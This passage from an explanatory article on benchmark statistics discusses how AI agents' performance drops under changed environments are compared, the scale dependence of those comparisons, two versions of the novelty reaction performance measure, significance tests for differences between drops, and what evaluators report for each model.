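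- On TB-2, GPT-5.4-mini again lost more than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

None of the TB-Lite comparisons pass, because the seven models finished in the same order as they started.

For the other 57 comparisons, some rescaling would reverse the order of the two drops, though that rescaling might be strange. GPT-OSS-120B lost more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ET-eval by all four summaries in the table above, even though neither range contains the other. An evaluator could reasonably report that difference along with the scales that support it, but should not be as confident about the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 on TB-Lite.

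A reversal can also be due to chance. GPT-5.5's range on ET-eval contains Kimi-2.6's only because Kimi-2.6 scored 0.2 points higher on the changed tasks, and scores vary far more than that between runs. Wagenmakers and colleagues call cases where two scores appear to be equal "borderline nonremovable", and warn against relying on them when a condition was too easy or too hard to reveal a small difference.

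GPT-5.4-mini led Kimi-2.6 by only 1.8 points on the original tasks, where both scored close to the ceiling, so that lead could also be luck. Even if the two models were really tied on those tasks, Kimi-2.6 would still have lost less on every scale, because it scored 12.8 points higher in the changed environment.

### Better agents with wider gaps

The size of a drop can also mislead when an evaluator compares two versions of the same agent. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary terminal tasks using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Its success rate on ET-eval rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. Its adaptation gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points even though it improved in both environments. As a share of the original score, the drop stayed at 80%.

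A second training method, ECHO, raised the scores to 68.7% and 26.3%. The model solved nearly four times as many changed tasks as before training, but the gap, at 42.4 points, was still wider. Choosing the version with the smallest gap would mean picking the untrained model, which scored worst of the three in both environments.

The setting with the smallest gap may also not be the one with the best scores. On ET-eval, Kimi-2.6 had its smallest gap, 17.4 points, at low reasoning effort, where it reasoned relatively little before each action. At medium effort the gap was 18.0 points, but the model scored higher on both the original tasks (92.7% against 90.1%) and the changed ones (74.7% against 72.7%).

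The main results also mix reasoning settings, matching the high-effort scores for GPT-5.4-mini and the medium-effort scores for Kimi-2.6 and GPT-OSS-120B. This affects one of the reversals. At medium effort, GPT-OSS-120B started above Grok-4.20 but finished 6.1 points below it on the changed tasks. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 84.2% to 35.3%, practically level with Grok-4.20's 35.5%. Kimi-2.6's advantage over GPT-5.4-mini holds up better. With both models at medium effort, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 91.4% to 53.8%, a larger loss than at high effort.

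When a test lets agents learn over repeated attempts, there are even more ways to rank them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times in a row and can use what they learned earlier.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score of the 11 models, 61.0 on a normalised scale, against 51.1 for Qwen 3.8 Max. But Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between its early and late attempts, by 25.2 points against 23.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring model is not necessarily the one that learns most from experience. However, a 2.2-point lead is small for a test with three trials per game. It also depends on the scale, as a difference between drops does, because the two models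 started from different levels.

### Two measures called novelty reaction performance

Researchers in DARPA's SAIL-ON effort used the name *novelty reaction performance* for two different measures. Both compare an agent's score after a change, *P*, with a baseline agent's score before it, *B*. According to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, the evaluators of the Monopoly agents calculated

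*P* / *B*,

where both scores are win rates. Pinto and colleagues calculate

*P* / (*B* + *P*).

If *R* is the value of the Monopoly measure, Pinto and colleagues' measure equals *R* / (1 + *R*). An agent that matches the baseline agent's original score gets 1 on the Monopoly measure and 0.5 on Pinto and colleagues' measure. An agent that scores half as much gets 0.5 and 0.33. A published value of 0.5 can therefore mean that an agent matched the baseline agent's original score or reached half of it, depending on the formula.

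The two measures always rank agents the same way on a single trial with the same baseline, but they can disagree when an evaluator averages over several trials. Suppose one agent matches the baseline score in both of its trials, while another scores a fifth of the baseline in one trial and twice the baseline in the other. The steady agent averages 1.0 on the Monopoly measure and the erratic one averages 1.1. On Pinto and colleagues' measure, the steady agent averages 0.50 and the erratic one 0.42, because very high scores add less to that measure.

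The Monopoly results also show why a report should state which baseline it uses. A team from Arizona State University and Tufts University entered an agent that played trials of 100 games against three scripted opponents, and the rules changed at some point in each trial. Before any change, their agent won 76.48% of its games and the next best team's agent won 63.61%. The evaluators tested several kinds of change, including hard "class" changes, which introduce new kinds of object or action. Under these, the Arizona–Tufts agent won 28.9% and the best competitor won 43.2%.

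The paper doesn't give the baseline agent's own win rate. The table assumes 25%, which is what one of four equal players would win.

| Measure | Arizona–Tufts agent | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate after the change / 25% | 1.16 | 1.73 |
| Pinto and colleagues' formula, with *B* = 25% | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Win rate after the change / 76.48% or 63.61% | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The Arizona–Tufts agent did better than parity on both versions of novelty reaction performance, even though it had lost 62% of its wins. Both versions compare the agent with a weaker player, so an agent that starts far ahead can lose most of its advantage and still look successful. Dividing an agent's win rate after the change by its original win rate, as in the last row, shows the loss.

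The last figure in the table, 0.68, may combine results from two different teams, because "best competitor" means the best of the other teams under each condition. No competitor won more than 63.61% before the change, so the team that won 43.2% after it lost at most 20.4 points. The Arizona–Tufts agent lost 47.6 points. It started ahead of that team and finished behind it, whichever team it was, so the reversal holds on every scale.

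Other rows of the results don't support even this conclusion. Under hard changes to attributes such as rents and mortgage rates, the Arizona–Tufts agent's win rate fell by 15.0 points to 61.5%, while the best competitor's was 46.2%. That competitor could have lost anywhere from 0 to 17.4 points, depending on its original win rate.

The Arizona–Tufts agent correctly detected hard class changes in 48% of trials, twice the best competitor's rate, so less frequent detection doesn't explain its poor win rate under those changes.

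For the reasons given earlier, novelty reaction performance is suited to comparing agents under the same change, not across different changes. Pinto and colleagues also measure improvement during a trial by dividing the agent's late score by the sum of its early and late scores. Under one Angry Birds change, an agent scored 0.53 on this measure, a statistically significant improvement, but its final performance only matched the baseline agents'. An agent can therefore learn during a test and still adapt no better than the baseline agents.

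### Testing the difference between two drops

A common mistake is to test each agent's drop separately and conclude that the agents differ because one drop is statistically significant and the other isn't. *Confused interactions* (Scientifically Sound, 2019) discusses an audit by Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers that looked for this mistake in leading journals. The post's author reports seeing it many times in published papers and while reviewing.

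The TB-2 results show how the mistake could arise. Suppose Singh and colleagues had run each task only once and measured the same drops, 12.4 points for Kimi-2.6 and 9.1 for GPT-5.5. Under the assumptions used earlier for repeated runs, each drop would have a standard error of about 6.3 points. Kimi-2.6's drop, at 1.98 standard errors, would be just significant at the 5% level, and GPT-5.5's, at 1.45, would not. But the drops differ by only 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 8.9 points, so we would have no reason to think GPT-5.5 adapts better.

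The quantity to test is the difference between the drops,

*D* = (*A*_original − *A*_changed) − (*B*_original − *B*_changed),

where *A* and *B* are the two agents' success rates. When the drops are independent and equally precise, the standard error of *D* is √2, or about 1.4, times that of a single drop.

For GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 on ET-eval, *D* is 32.6 − 18.0 = 14.6 points. Calculating an interval for *D* takes three steps, under the same assumptions as before: a single attempt has a variance of 0.11, and true drops vary between task pairs with a standard deviation of 35 points.

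1. With five runs of each task, the measured drop on one task pair has a variance of 2 × 0.11 / 5 + 0.35² = 0.1665.
2. Over 140 pairs, each model's average drop has a standard error of √(0.1665 / 140), or 3.4 points.
3. The difference has a standard error of √2 × 3.4, or 4.9 points, so the 95% interval is 14.6 ± 9.6, or about 5 to 24 points.

The interval excludes zero, so GPT-5.4-mini's performance probably drops more than Kimi-2.6's on tasks like these. But the interval is wide enough that the true difference could be small or larger than Kimi-2.6's whole drop.

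Both models attempted the same tasks, so pairing their results by task should narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.5 between the true drops, it would run from about 7 to 22 points. An evaluator who has the results for each task can avoid guessing the correlation by subtracting one model's drop from the other's on each task pair and calculating the standard error of those 140 differences. Bowyer and colleagues warn against normal-curve intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, so repeatedly resampling whole task pairs would be a useful check on the result.

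A pair of models picked from a long table because their results differ strikingly needs a stricter test. ET-eval has 21 pairs of models, so the Bonferroni correction would lower the cut-off for each from 5% to 0.24%. If the drops are independent, the p-value for GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 is about 0.28%, slightly above the cut-off. With the correlation of 0.5, it would be well below.

Comparing two confidence intervals by eye can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a difference that the data support. On ET-eval, the interval for the performance drop is about 16 to 29 points for GPT-5.5 and about 26 to 39 for GPT-5.4-mini. These intervals overlap, but the difference between the two drops is 10.1 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 19.7, which excludes zero.

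Even a statistically significant difference between two agents' drops can depend on the scale. GPT-5.5 lost significantly fewer percentage points than GPT-5.4-mini, but their losses were nearly equal on the log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale GPT-5.5 lost slightly more, 2.40 units compared with 2.36. An evaluator who claims that GPT-5.5 adapts better therefore has to justify using percentage points as well as report the interval.

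Detecting a difference between two agents' drops also takes far more runs than detecting a single drop. If every score is about equally noisy, detecting a difference as large as the drop itself takes twice as many runs per condition, and there are four conditions instead of two. Detecting a difference half as large as the drop takes eight times as many runs per condition, or 16 times as many in total. For the Monopoly agent, detecting a relative drop of 9% took about 900 games in each environment. Showing that one such agent drops by half as much as another would take roughly 7,200 games per agent in each environment, or 28,800 in all.

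### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), a well-known study of language models, shows what can happen when evaluators interpret drops without these tests. It turned questions from GSM8K, a popular set of maths word problems, into templates that generate new versions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post about an attempt to retest frontier models in 2026, lists the paper's three main claims: models' scores vary noticeably when the same question has different names and numbers; scores decline when the numbers change; and adding an irrelevant statement to a question lowers scores by up to 65%, which suggests that the models match patterns instead of reasoning.

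In *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) used the paper as a case study. They argue that many evaluations of language models lack the statistical analysis needed to support their conclusions, which makes researchers overconfident in results that may not hold up. They published a version at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

Variation in a model's scores proves little on its own, because scores also vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, the difference between its scores on two such sets has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so it will often appear to gain or lose 5 points or more even when its ability hasn't changed. Before describing a model as unstable, the evaluator has to compare the observed spread with the spread expected from chance.

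Small declines in many models can still together be good evidence. If 16 out of 20 models score lower on the new questions, and each was equally likely to go up or down, the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 1.2%. But this calculation assumes the models' results are independent, and the models all answered the same questions. If the new questions include harder numbers, most models will decline together. The declines would then be good evidence that the new questions are harder, but little evidence about how the models reason.

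Even a significant decline has several possible causes. A model may have memorised the original wording, may lose track of which object has which property, or may make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers. New questions with numbers about as large as those in the originals would help rule out the last cause.

These objections apply much less to the irrelevant-statement result, because a 65% drop is clearly more than noise even without a careful significance test. Explaining the drop still requires the kind of causal checks described earlier, and finding out whether models with smaller drops reason better requires a test of the difference between their drops.

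### What to report for each agent

To judge a comparison, readers need to know each agent's scores before and after the change, how precise the estimated drop is, how many runs it is based on, and which agent's results the evaluator used to select the changes. The table gives this information for three of the models on ET-eval. The intervals use the assumptions from the worked example and apply to similar tasks in general.

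| Model | Original | Changed | Drop in points (95% interval) | Runs | Role in selecting the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 (16 to 29) | 5 on each of 140 pairs | Proposed, built and checked the changes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 (26 to 39) | 5 on each of 140 pairs | Its scores helped set the difficulty labels used for sampling |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 (11 to 25) | 5 on each of 140 pairs | None |

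With the raw scores, and not just the drop, readers can calculate a relative drop or a loss in standard units, check whether one agent's range contains another's, and see whether any score is too close to the ceiling or floor to be informative. The last column shows where selection may have favoured or disadvantaged a model. Evaluators should also state each model's reasoning effort, since a different setting nearly erased the reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20.

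If the test covers several kinds of change, the average drop depends on the mix. An average can also hide differences between agents. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) reanalysed results from a competition in which agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Two agents had similar overall success rates, but one did well whenever the reward was large and close, while the other succeeded and failed with no clear pattern. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the predictable agent may be better to deploy, because its users can avoid the situations in which it fails.

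Evaluators can break down a drop in the same way. AGNI sorts its changes into four kinds, according to whether they affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do or how the environment responds. However, the drop for each kind is less precise because it is estimated from fewer pairs. If the 140 pairs were split evenly, each kind would have 35, and the standard error of a model's drop would double to about 7 points. Two models' drops on one kind of change would then have to differ by about 19 points to be statistically significant, so a breakdown on a test of this size can suggest where an agent is weak but will rarely prove it.
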